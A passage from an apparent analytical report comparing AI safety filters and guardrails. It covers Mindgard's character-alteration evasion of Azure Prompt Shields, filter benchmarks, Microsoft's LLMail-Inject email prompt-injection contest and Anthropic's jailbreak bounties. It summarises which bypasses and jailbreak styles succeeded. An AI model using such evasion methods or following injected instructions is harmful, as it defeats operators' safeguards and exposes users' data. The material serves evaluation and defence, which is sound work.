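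The forum samples are also an odd test of a chatbot, because hateful sentences copied from a forum usually don't contain a request for the model. The moderation results apply more directly to websites that use the filter to screen users' posts, a case Mindgard also mentions. On such a site, bypassing the filter is nearly all it takes to cause harm, because other people can read the post as soon as it gets through.

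Mindgard also warned of exposed confidential information and unauthorised access to internal systems. These are predictions about other applications, because its experiment, as described, included no confidential data or internal systems. Mindgard named no victims. AVID (2026), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, credits William Hackett and Lewis Birch of Mindgard with the moderation finding and lists no impact. These omissions are weak evidence that nobody was harmed, because an outsider would rarely learn that a particular message had got past a filter.

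Mindgard had a commercial interest in a striking result, because it ran the test on the platform it sells and ended its post by inviting readers to try that platform. This is a reason to check its arithmetic and be wary of its broader warnings, but it doesn't make the measurements wrong. Microsoft disputed how much the findings mattered in its reply to CSO, but did not challenge the figures.

### Disclosure and Microsoft's response

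Mindgard noticed the weakness on 20 February 2024. On 4 March it reported the flaw in the moderation filter to the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles outside reports of security flaws, and Microsoft acknowledged the report on 7 March. Mindgard reported the flaw in Prompt Shields separately on 6 June. Mindgard says that the disclosure closed on 18 June, and that Microsoft rated the issue moderate in severity and said fixes would come in later updates. The press release dates Microsoft's acknowledgement to June, which may refer to this assessment.

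Microsoft had much less time to respond to the second report than to the first before Mindgard published the finding. Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety Guardrail Evasion* (2024), a notice about the moderation filter, appeared on 18 June, 106 days after the first report. Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024) appeared on 24 June, 18 days after the second. Each notice summarised its finding in a few sentences and left out the detection figures. The findings received wide publicity with the press release at the end of October.

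According to Mindgard, Microsoft had deployed "stronger mitigations to reduce the impact" of the weakness by October. In its press release, Mindgard more vaguely attributes the improvement to "outright fixes or improvements in detection". Mindgard published no new detection rates with either statement, so readers can't tell how much of the altered text the mitigations stopped.

Microsoft told CSO that it had investigated the report and strengthened its filters. It said the techniques affected only the user's own session and posed no security risk to other users. It also said they worked on "a small number of prompts" that people would not encounter when using the service as intended, and that it had other layers of protection besides Prompt Shields.

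The point about sessions is reasonable for a user who jailbreaks a chatbot that has no access to other people's data. It is much weaker for the moderation filter, because a website that uses the filter to screen posts will show everyone the ones the filter misses. The "small number of prompts" may be accurate as a share of Microsoft's traffic, but the character changes that worked got most of Mindgard's samples past the filter, and an attacker can choose to send only text altered in those ways.

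Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive and a professor at Lancaster University, replied that Microsoft's own Security Response Center had classified the findings as vulnerabilities. He told CSO that even if few prompts were affected, the service was "not functioning as intended or stated". The two sides disagreed partly because Garraghan was judging whether the filter works when someone tries to defeat it, while Microsoft was describing the risk to ordinary users.

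### Later versions and the 2025 retest

Mindgard reported on a preview version of Prompt Shields. Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Content Safety* dates the public preview to March 2024 and the general release to August, two months after Mindgard's report. The preview status partly excuses the detector's poor results but not the moderation filter's, since Azure AI Content Safety had been on general release since October 2023.

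Microsoft's release notes up to October 2024 list no fix for either weakness. Microsoft may still have strengthened the filters, as it said, because it doesn't announce every change. Bedhiafi (2025), a volunteer moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, told a customer that the Azure OpenAI content filter has no public changelog. Customers therefore can't easily find out when a fix arrived or which weakness it addressed.

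In an April 2025 follow-up, Hackett and colleagues tested Prompt Shields again, this time in front of GPT-4o-mini. They reported that it caught 89.74% of unaltered jailbreaks, almost the same as in 2024, but only 58.92% of unaltered prompt injections. After character changes, it missed an average of 60.15% of the jailbreaks and 71.98% of the injections.

The retest is a poor measure of Microsoft's fixes. Hackett and colleagues averaged their results over a larger set of character changes than the 2024 test used, and they did not say when they tested Prompt Shields. If they tested it after October 2024, the mitigations had left much of the weakness in place. The jailbreak set was also small. The 89.74% corresponds to 70 of 78 prompts, so the true rate for similar prompts could plausibly be anywhere between about 81% and 95%.

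The prompt injection figures before and after alteration seem to come from different samples. The 58.92% matches 383 of 650 attack examples, but Hackett and colleagues describe removing the jailbreaks from those 650 and keeping 476. The difference between the two rates is therefore not a reliable estimate of the alterations' effect.

The retest was not independent either, since Hackett, Birch and Garraghan co-wrote the paper reporting it. Microsoft has changed the service again since then. The service is now called Content Safety in Foundry Control Plane, and Microsoft says it regularly adds new defences to Prompt Shields, so neither set of results measures the filters it sells today.

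## Benchmark comparisons of cloud providers' filters

Mindgard tested one company's filters on text altered to evade them. A customer choosing between providers also needs to know how different companies' filters handle the same prompts, and how many harmless prompts each one blocks. Testers can compare filters by running a benchmark, a fixed set of labelled texts, through each one.

### Three cloud platforms with the same model

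Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the built-in filters of three major cloud platforms. Unit 42 is the research team of Palo Alto Networks, which sells security products for AI systems. It finished the tests before 10 March 2025. It identified the platforms only by number, so customers can't use the results to choose a provider.

Unit 42 ran the same underlying model on every platform so that differences in alignment training would not affect the comparison. It set all the filters for harmful content and prompt attacks to their strictest settings. The 1,000 harmless prompts included general-knowledge questions, maths problems, requests to review Python code and descriptions of photographs. Some used alarming words innocently, as in a question about the history of the war on drugs. The 123 attacks came from JailbreakBench, a public collection of jailbreaks,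 and Unit 42 picked only those that human evaluators had judged successful.

| Platform | Attacks blocked at input | Harmless prompts blocked at input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 of 123 (52.8%) | 1 of 1,000 (0.1%) |
| 2 | 112 of 123 (91.1%) | 6 of 1,000 (0.6%) |
| 3 | 114 of 123 (92.7%) | 131 of 1,000 (13.1%) |

Platform 2 blocked 47 more attacks than Platform 1 and only five more harmless prompts. Platform 3 blocked only two more attacks than Platform 2 but 125 more harmless prompts. However, each provider decides how strict its strictest setting is. Platform 3 might have matched Platform 2 at a more lenient setting, which Unit 42 did not test.

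The figure for Platform 1 is slightly uncertain because Unit 42 reports 65 attacks blocked and 51 missed, which leaves seven unaccounted for. If the filter also blocked those seven, it caught 59% of the attacks.

All seven harmless prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 blocked were requests to review code, and Unit 42 suspects the filters reacted to keywords or formatting. Maths problems made up 95 of Platform 3's 131 false positives. Of the 71 attacks that Unit 42 lists as missed on the three platforms, 59 used role-play.

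### Why the output filters blocked so little

The output filters blocked two answers to the jailbreak prompts on Platform 1, one on Platform 2 and none on Platform 3. They had very little to block, because the input filters had already stopped many of the attacks and the model answered most of the rest with refusals, which don't need blocking. The low counts therefore don't show a near-total failure of the output filters.

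Unit 42 also reports results with the input filters switched off. The model itself refused 109 of the 123 attacks and gave harmful answers to the other 14. The output filters blocked 9 of those 14 answers on Platform 1 (64%), 13 on Platform 2 (93%) and 8 on Platform 3 (57%). These recall rates are far higher than the 0% to 1.6% that results from dividing the first set of counts by all 123 attacks.

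Fourteen answers are too few to rank the platforms. A filter that catches 8 of 14 could plausibly have a true recall between about 29% and 82%. The results do show that output filters can miss harmful answers even at their strictest settings, since each platform let through between one and six.

The model's refusals also greatly reduced the harm from missed attacks. At least 51 of the 123 attacks got past Platform 1's input filter, but only five, or about 4% of the 123, led to a harmful answer that reached the user, and none did on the other two platforms.

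### When attacks are rare

About 11% of Unit 42's prompts were attacks. Most services receive a much smaller share, which makes false positives more important. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 requests are attacks and that each input filter performs as it did in the test:

| Platform | Attacks blocked, of 10 | Harmless requests blocked, of 9,990 | Attacks as a share of all blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
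| 1 | about 5 | about 10 | 35% |
| 2 | about 9 | about 60 | 13% |
| 3 | about 9 | about 1,309 | 0.7% |

The last column is the filter's precision:

precision = harmful items blocked ÷ all items blocked

Platform 3 would block about 141 harmless requests for every attack it blocked. In Unit 42's own test, 47% of the prompts Platform 3 blocked were attacks. The filter's accuracy is the same in both calculations, but attacks make up a much smaller share of requests in the first.

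The number of false positives also depends on what people ask. Platform 3 would probably do worse for a maths tutoring service than these figures suggest, and better for a furniture shop. If the customer only annotates suspicious requests, someone would have to review about 1,300 of them to find nine attacks.

### F1 and rules outside a filter's scope

Many benchmarks combine precision and recall into a single score called F1:

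F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. It also depends on the share of harmful items in the benchmark, because precision does. Platform 3's input filter has an F1 of 62% on Unit 42's prompts. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 90% if half the prompts were attacks and 1.4% if 1 in 1,000 were. F1 scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless both contain a similar share of harmful items.

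In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guardrails by F1 and recall on more than 100,000 items in eight domains, including social media, finance, law and cybersecurity. They collected over 150 policies from companies, regulators and professional bodies and extracted more than 1,000 rules. Language models then wrote texts that broke each rule and changed each text as little as possible to produce a harmless version. About half the items are harmful, and a filter has to judge a text's intention as well as its subject.

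The two hosted services from Microsoft and Amazon had very different recall:

| Domain | Azure AI Content Safety | Bedrock Guardrails | Highest of the 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging and posting on social media | 12.7% | 27.9% | 85.1% |
| Finance | 0.0% | 53.0% | 86.0% |
| Law | 0.3% | 33.1% | 86.6% |
| Cybersecurity | 1.8% | 79.7% | 90.2% |

Azure's 0% in finance is weak evidence of the quality of its classifiers, because a request for help with insider trading usually falls outside Microsoft's four harm categories. Amazon's misconduct category probably explains part of its lead. A bank that relied on Azure AI Content Safety alone to enforce its rules on financial crime would still have a serious gap, because it had chosen an unsuitable product.

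Scope does not explain all of Azure's low scores, though. Kang and colleagues also report F1 scores for 23 categories of Instagram rules, some of which fall within Microsoft's four categories. The table compares Azure with Bedrock and with LLM Guard, a guardrail that uses OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4o.

| Instagram rule category | Azure | Bedrock | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment of protected groups | 33% | 60% | 89% |
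| Suicide, self-injury and eating disorders | 44% | 47% | 81% |
| Adult sexual content and nudity | 34% | 54% | 71% |
| Graphic violence and gore | 42% | 30% | 77% |
| Fraud and scams | 1% | 38% | 84% |
| Intellectual property and brands | 0% | 18% | 70% |

Azure scored close to zero on fraud and intellectual property, which Microsoft's categories don't cover. On the four subjects they do cover, it scored between 33% and 44%. Azure did better than Bedrock on graphic violence, but LLM Guard did much better than both.

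The settings may account for some of the remaining gap. Kang and colleagues say in their appendix that they kept each guardrail's default configuration, but they do not state the threshold they used for Azure. They deliberately included veiled violations, which may have scored below Microsoft's usual medium threshold. They also describe the service as providing no explicit score, although Microsoft documents its severity grades. It is therefore unclear how much a stricter threshold would have helped.

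Two of the researchers work at Virtue AI, which sells guardrails, but the comparison did not include a Virtue AI product. The researchers also tested five of the strongest guardrails against texts modified to evade them. The attacks' average success rate ranged from 20% to 93%, depending on the guardrail. Neither Azure's nor Amazon's filter was among the five.

### Languages other than English

Filters also make mistakes when nobody is trying to evade them. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) compared filters in English and seven Southeast Asian languages: Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tagalog, Tamil, Thai and Vietnamese. The clearest comparison uses 600 prompts from existing English benchmarks. Native speakers corrected machine translations of these prompts, so the content stayed the same across languages.

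The researchers measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which is roughly a filter's average precision as its threshold moves from strict to lenient. A perfect filter scores 100, and one that assigns scores at random gets about 58, the percentage of these prompts that are harmful.

| Service | English | Southeast Asian languages |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 80.0 | 74.5 |
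| Google Model Armor | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 88.0 | 78.3 |

The services' scores fell by six to ten points, which was between a quarter and a third of their advantage over random scoring. Results were worst in Tamil and Burmese across the guardrails tested. The score for GPT-4o, which the researchers simply asked to classify the prompts, fell only from 94.9 to 92.3. This fits the theoretical argument that a large model can interpret texts that a smaller filter can't.

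Because AUPRC covers all thresholds, an unsuitable default setting cannot explain these falls. But customers can't use AUPRC to predict how many errors they will see at their own threshold. OpenAI's lead over the other two may be partly due to its finer scores. Its service returns a continuous number, while Model Armor has only four levels and therefore fewer thresholds.

Scores were much lower on prompts asking for content that might violate local customs or taboos. Azure scored 37.6 in English and 30.2 in the other languages, and OpenAI scored 45.5 and 40.3. Only about 22% of these prompts were labeled "harmful", so random scoring would get about 22. The drop from the general prompts therefore overstates how much worse the filters did, though Azure was not far above chance.

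The labels were also less certain, because annotators disagreed more about cultural questions, such as criticism of Thailand's royal family. Just over half of the prompts were labeled "sensitive", a label the researchers also used when there was no majority. They counted sensitive prompts as safe, so a filter lost points for flagging a request that some local people found offensive.

### Hate without slurs, and slurs without hate

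English text causes similar difficulties when its meaning depends on context. For *Lost in Moderation* (2025), Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent more than five million queries to five commercial moderation services between March and August 2024. They evaluated the services using both default-style yes-or-no decisions and measures that don't depend on a threshold. Two of their four datasets show how the type of hate speech affects the errors. HateXplain contains short texts with mostly explicit hate, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) focuses on stereotypes and implied insults.

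| Service | HateXplain: hate missed | HateXplain: harmless text flagged | SBIC: hate missed | SBIC: harmless text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 20% | 44% | 25% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 4% | 77% | 22% | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 9% | 41% | 53% | 9% |
| Azure Content Moderator | 10% | 61% | 42% | 32% |
| Perspective, also from Google | 21% | 42% | 55% | 22% |

Every service missed more of the implicit hate than of the explicit, and wrongly flagged more harmless text in the explicit dataset. One would expect this if the services relied heavily on particular words. Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often treated the names of groups, such as "black", as signs of hate, and tended to flag slurs that members of a group had reclaimed and replies that condemned hate speech.

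In one extreme case, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Since 200 of the 400 were harmless, it flagged at least 185 harmless texts. A website that automatically deleted everything the service flagged would remove most harmless discussion resembling those texts, along with the abuse.

Part of the problem is the choice of threshold. On ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written implicit hate, OpenAI's filter scored a hateful text above a harmless one about 87% of the time, but it classified only 70% of the texts correctly at the threshold used. A better threshold could correct some of those mistakes, so the researchers urged providers to give customers more guidance on choosing one.

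The audit is less informative about today's guardrails for language models. Azure Content Moderator is older than Azure AI Content Safety, and Amazon Comprehend and Google Natural Language are separate from Bedrock Guardrails and Model Armor. The findings are still relevant to newer filters, which also have to distinguish an insult from a quotation of one.

### Comparisons from 2026

Security vendors have run several of the best-known comparisons of guardrails. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) point to an index from the vendor Guardrails AI in which the company's own products lead most categories. The three, none of whom works for a guardrail vendor, tested 33 systems from 17 developers, including specialised filters and general-purpose models instructed to act as filters.

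Specialised filters did well at recognising openly harmful requests. Qwen3Guard, a model whose weights anyone can download, caught 94.9% of them and blocked none of the 300 harmless prompts. No hosted moderation filter from Microsoft, Amazon, Google or OpenAI was in the leading group. However, a filter with a true false-positive rate of about 1% could also block none of 300 harmless prompts, and at that rate it would wrongly block about 100 requests in the earlier example of 10,000. The researchers also made the task easier by leaving out borderline cases.

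The filters agreed much less on jailbreaks. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, detected 95.3% of harmful jailbreak prompts but also flagged 81.9% of harmless requests phrased as jailbreaks. OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 detected 90.5% of the harmful prompts and flagged 15.9% of the harmless ones.

Whether Lakera's 81.9% is an error rate depends on what the customer wants to stop. Suppose a user asks for a cake recipe but surrounds the request with instructions to ignore the developer's rules. Waibl and colleagues count this as harmless because the user only wants a recipe, but a developer who wants to prevent any tampering with an assistant would want a prompt-attack detector to flag it. The 81.9% also doesn't apply to all harmless traffic, since ordinary customers seldom phrase their requests like jailbreaks.

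The specialised detectors, including Lakera Guard and PIGuard, performed better than general-purpose models at detecting prompt injection. Lakera Guard detected 95.6% of attacks and wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts, while PIGuard detected 92.1% and wrongly flagged only 0.3%. If 10 of every 10,000 requests were attacks, Lakera Guard would wrongly flag about 1,439 harmless requests and PIGuard about 30. No general-purpose model detected more than 69.2% of attacks, but the researchers had told these models to look for harm, not for injected instructions.

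General-purpose models also take longer. GPT-5.2 took about 1.1 seconds per prompt in the moderation tests, compared with 0.13 to 0.19 seconds for Qwen3Guard. An agent that checks every tool call and tool response would face that delay many times during one task.

Good results on one benchmark may not carry over to another. *CorrectGuard* (Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman, 2026) tested three downloadable guardrails on 13 public datasets. Qwen3Guard, which had missed only about 5% of harmful requests in BELLS-O, missed an average of 46% across these datasets. The other two missed 49% and 59%.

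The main reason is probably that the tasks differed. Several of the 13 datasets consist of prompt injections or attempts to extract information, while Qwen3Guard is mainly a moderation filter. BELLS-O also ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts controversial content as harmful. Customers can't infer from either average how a filter will perform in a particular application, whose traffic may resemble none of the datasets. Faulkner and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, note that privacy rules can prevent providers from checking a filter's decisions on real traffic.

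They tried to address this by training separate models to predict whether each guardrail decision was correct. The predictions helped identify decisions worth rechecking, but they did not reliably estimate the guardrail's overall accuracy.

### Familiar prompts and changing filters

JailbreakBench is public, so a provider could have used its prompts to train or adjust a filter before Unit 42 tested it. The filter would then recognise those prompts more reliably than new ones, and its score would be too high. Unit 42's results don't show whether this happened.

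Waibl and colleagues also object to using JailbreakBench this way because it was built to test whether models resist jailbreaks, and some of its prompts come from a search for wording that works on a particular model. A filter's score therefore depends partly on which model the prompts were designed to attack.

The same researchers found that new prompts can also favour some filters. In their own benchmark, a small model from the French company Mistral initially detected about 97% of the harmful requests. A modified Mistral model had written some of those requests, and the researchers suspected that the filter was responding to the related model's style. After they had another model paraphrase the 380 machine-written requests, the filter's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much. Language models also wrote the items in POLY-GUARD, which could give related guardrails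 a similar advantage.

Even a fair benchmark score can become outdated if the provider changes the filter. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments about three months later and got consistent results, so hosted filters do not necessarily change from month to month. But three of the five services did not disclose the date of the underlying model, which makes it hard to know whether a published result still applies.

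An update can also make a filter worse at one task while improving it overall. Kang and colleagues compared four generations of Meta's Llama Guard on Instagram's rules. Average F1 rose from 29% in the first generation to 61% in the fourth, but the score for harassment of protected groups fell from 78% in the third to 73% in the fourth. Meta releases each generation as a separate download, so a customer can keep using the one it has tested. Customers of a hosted filter that updates automatically, such as Amazon's, can't stay on the version they tested.

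## Public challenges that test filters against many attackers

In a public challenge, the organisers put a filter in front of a model, offer prizes for getting past it, and let many people keep trying. Researchers call this adaptive testing because participants can change their approach when an attempt fails, as real attackers do. A benchmark is less realistic because it sends the same prepared prompts however the filter responds.

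The share of attacks that a filter catches is less informative when participants can retry as often as they like, so organisers also report how much effort each success took, in attempts, hours or money. Two filters may each catch 99% of attacks, yet one may take an afternoon to bypass and the other weeks. Challenge results are also biased, because participants stop when the prize no longer seems worth the time, and organisers often give them more information than a real attacker would have.

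### Microsoft's simulated email assistant

Microsoft tested Prompt Shields against many attackers in LLMail-Inject, a public competition that ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025, *LLMail-Inject*). The core organisers worked at Microsoft, so, unlike Mindgard, they had no commercial reason to make Prompt Shields look weak.

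Each participant played a stranger writing to someone who uses an AI email assistant. The stranger's email had to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address, which the user had not asked it to do. In two of the four scenarios, the user requested a summary of recent emails, so the assistant always read the stranger's email. In the other two, the assistant searched the mailbox for a topic, so the stranger's email also had to appear in the results. The fourth scenario simulated data theft. The stranger's email had to make the assistant find a profit forecast in another email and send it out.

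Participants knew which defence they faced and roughly how it worked. They never saw the assistant's answer, but after each attempt they learned which stages it had passed, and there was no penalty for failing.

The organisers tested Prompt Shields, spotlighting, TaskTracker and an LLM judge. TaskTracker is a probe that compares the model's activations before and after it reads the emails, to detect whether its task has changed. The LLM judge is a language model instructed to look for injections. In a fifth condition, an email had to get past all four defences. The assistant ran on either GPT-4o-mini or Phi-3, a smaller model whose weights anyone can download.

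### Single and combined defences

The success rates in this table come from the first phase and cover the data-theft scenario with GPT-4o-mini. The attempt counts are averages over all four scenarios and include only teams that eventually succeeded. For the last column, Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the detectors on 1,000 real workplace emails from the energy company Enron.

| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Ordinary emails flagged |
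|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 159 | 4.0% |
| LLM judge | 31.8% | 506 | 5.0% |
| All combined | 16.6% | – | 10.0% |

Prompt Shields was the easiest defence to beat, but it was also the only detector that flagged none of the ordinary emails. A stricter threshold might have narrowed the gap. The combined defence was much harder to beat, but Abdelnabi and colleagues consider its false-alarm rate too high for real use without further adjustment. It would flag about five emails a day for someone who receives 50.

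The mean number of attempts for Prompt Shields is 89, but the standard deviation is 426, so a few very persistent teams must have raised the mean, and most successful teams probably needed far fewer attempts.

If a team's success against one defence were unrelated to its success against the others, only about 4% of teams would have beaten all four (0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318). The actual share was four times as high. Skilled teams presumably did well against every defence, and weaker ones may have skipped the hardest condition.

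The organisers also recorded what the assistant did when a detector had flagged the email, which shows how many attacks the detectors prevented. In the first phase, about 24,400 submissions made the assistant send exactly the right message, and detectors had flagged about 21,400 of them (88%). About 180,000 submissions went undetected, but only 7,200 of those made the assistant send anything, and only about 3,000, less than 1% of all submissions, met every condition. Flagged emails triggered a message in 19% of cases, compared with 4% for undetected ones. Wording that evades a detector may also be less effective on the model, though some undetected submissions were probably harmless text that participants sent to test a filter.

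After the competition, Abdelnabi and colleagues reran the detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant send a message. Two versions of Prompt Shields caught 60.4% and 67.8%, and the LLM judge caught 99.4%. Despite this near-perfect rate, almost a third of the teams that attacked the judge in the data-theft scenario got past it, since a team needs only one email that works. The organisers revised the judge's instructions between phases, so the two results may not be for exactly the same judge.

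For the second phase, the organisers updated Prompt Shields, blocked earlier attacks and close paraphrases of them, and strengthened the other defences. Nobody then beat the full combination of defences with GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the second phase drew only a quarter as many submissions, and the organisers cannot say which change helped because they made them all at once. The attacks also became harder to catch, and the newer Prompt Shields detected only 48.7% of the second-phase emails that had triggered a message.

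The challenge emails also exposed weaknesses that older benchmarks had missed. GPT-5 came out after the competition, yet 22.8% of the challenge emails that Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed on it succeeded. At most 0.2% of the attacks in existing benchmarks for agents worked on the same model.

### Anthropic's bounty and public demonstration

The best evidence that developers can make filters much stronger comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes filters for a few severe harms, mainly help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's researchers write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the filter should allow and forbid. A language model uses the list to generate many example conversations, along with translations, paraphrases and disguised versions. The researchers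 use these examples to train one classifier on inputs and another on outputs. The output classifier reassesses the answer with every new token and can stop it midway.

The researchers were most concerned about universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. An untrained person trying to make a weapon would need many correct answers, so just one would be of little use.

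Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total (uncertainty range 3,242 to 7,417). None of their 113 reports answered all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unrestricted model gives. One report seemed to, but a fault in the surrounding software let participants receive more text after the output classifier flagged an answer.

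The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's own chat service, which made it too strict to sell. Sharma and colleagues then built a more lenient version for chemical weapons and tested it on machine-generated jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the jailbreaks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry. Running the model with the classifiers took 23.7% more computation.

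These jailbreaks did not adapt, so the public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test. Over a week, 339 people spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants later did, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal operation it could have investigated persistent users and fixed weaknesses.

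Participants found one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, but that total includes the time of everyone who failed, so it indicates how rare success was among people who tried. In later tests of a similar system, participants found four attacks that got it to answer every question in at least half the usual detail. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each, which suggests how long a capable attacker might need.

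### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports those later tests and three new designs. The "exchange" classifier reads the answer together with the question, because an answer can look harmless without it. The two-stage system checks all traffic with a classifier that uses little compute, then passes suspicious conversations to a better one. The final system uses a probe on the model's activations for the first check and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second.

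In this table, a high-risk weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute use is relative to the older design.

| System | Attempts | High-risk weaknesses | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
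| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest improvement is that the filters need less computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation when it protects Claude Opus 4. The same post reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in the 2025 paper to 0.05%. Compared with the older design in the table, refusals fell by only about a third.

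The gain in robustness is less certain than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 high-risk weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Even that calculation assumes the attempts were independent, and Anthropic changed the questions and payments between some of the tests.

No participant found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Nobody in the bounty had found one for the two-stage system either, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty found one with substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty without a winner can therefore mean that the people able to break the system did not enter.

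Attackers who get past such filters may also get worse answers. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that had worked on the older design. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers, because an attacker could look for a method that degrades the answers less.

### How much expert time an attack takes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, has measured how much effort it takes to jailbreak models from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for questions about biological misuse took an expert ten minutes on the earlier model and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long.

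The two times come from different models. The ten minutes were spent finding and applying a weakness that was already public, and the seven hours were spent inventing a new method. The difference still matters, because a beginner can copy a published jailbreak but would probably need far longer than an expert to invent one. The seven-hour figure also applies only until somebody publishes the method or the provider fixes the weakness.

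The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. Some recent models could be jailbroken with simple, widely known methods, and jailbreaks were often much easier to find for subjects other than biological misuse. More capable models were hardly more robust, with capability explaining only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

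Results from 2026 were also uneven. In February, the UK AI Security Institute introduced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version.

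The research organisation FAR.AI measures an attacker's effort in money. In July, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300, while FAR.AI's own attempts to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol failed. The security vendor Penligent says that, according to OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours.

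Nasr and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that adaptive attacks defeated most of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. This is compatible with the sharp rise in effort that the UK institute measured, because a defence that lasts seven hours still fails, like one that lasts ten minutes, if the test is whether a determined expert can eventually break it. The difference matters much more to a provider whose typical attacker is a curious customer than to one that faces a well-funded group. If a provider publishes only a static catch rate, its customers can't tell how long either kind of attacker would need.

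### From weapons filters to general moderation

LLMail-Inject tested a detector that Microsoft sells, so its results apply directly to hosted services, at least for the versions of early 2025. The other results are harder to apply because the UK institute and FAR.AI attacked complete systems that combine alignment training with filters, and Anthropic's filters cover a few subjects that most users never mention.

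A strict filter blocks fewer harmless messages when its subject is narrow. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 2% of the harmless messages about its subject and none about anything else. If the subject is weapons chemistry and accounts for one message in 1,000, the filter blocks 2 harmless messages in every 100,000. If the subject is violence, and one message in ten mentions it because people discuss news, games and novels, the filter blocks 200. A general moderation filter as strict as Anthropic's would therefore interrupt far more people.

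Guardrails for other companies' models generally could not copy the final system's probe, but a hosted service could adopt the exchange and two-stage designs because they need only the text of the conversation. Google's Model Armor, for example, would benefit from checking each prompt and response together. Sharma and colleagues argue that developers can adapt their method to a new subject by rewriting the constitution, but they tested it only on weapons. A constitution for hate speech would need rules for cases on which human annotators disagree, such as reclaimed slurs and quoted insults.

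Anthropic also defines success more loosely than a website that screens users' posts would. It counts a filter as holding if no single method extracts detailed answers to all the test questions, whereas the website's filter fails as soon as one hateful post appears. By that stricter standard, even the prototype that refused 44% of traffic failed repeatedly. More than 30 of the bounty reports included an answer to the easiest question that was at least half as detailed as an unrestricted model's, although participants often earned such scores by exploiting the grading.

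## Evidence from filters in everyday operation

The organisers of a challenge choose a filter's settings and make sure it is running. In everyday use, a customer may have left out a check or turned off blocking, or the filter may be temporarily unavailable. A harmful message can then get through even if the classifier would have recognised it.

### Settings that leave traffic unchecked

Microsoft's default policy for text models lets low-severity content through and does not list document attacks. Microsoft trained and tested the harm classifiers in eight languages: English, German, Japanese, Spanish, French, Italian, Portuguese and Chinese. It warns that quality may vary in other languages. None of the seven Southeast Asian languages in SEA-SafeguardBench is among the eight, which may partly explain Azure's lower scores on that benchmark.

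Customers can change most of this. They need Microsoft's approval to switch off the four harm categories, but Microsoft describes jailbreak detection as optional. Other gaps open only in particular set-ups, which Microsoft documents across several pages:

| Set-up | Effect |
|---|---|
| The application uses Whisper, a speech-recognition model | The filters do not examine its inputs or outputs |
| The developer built the agent outside Microsoft's own agent service | Agent guardrails do not apply |
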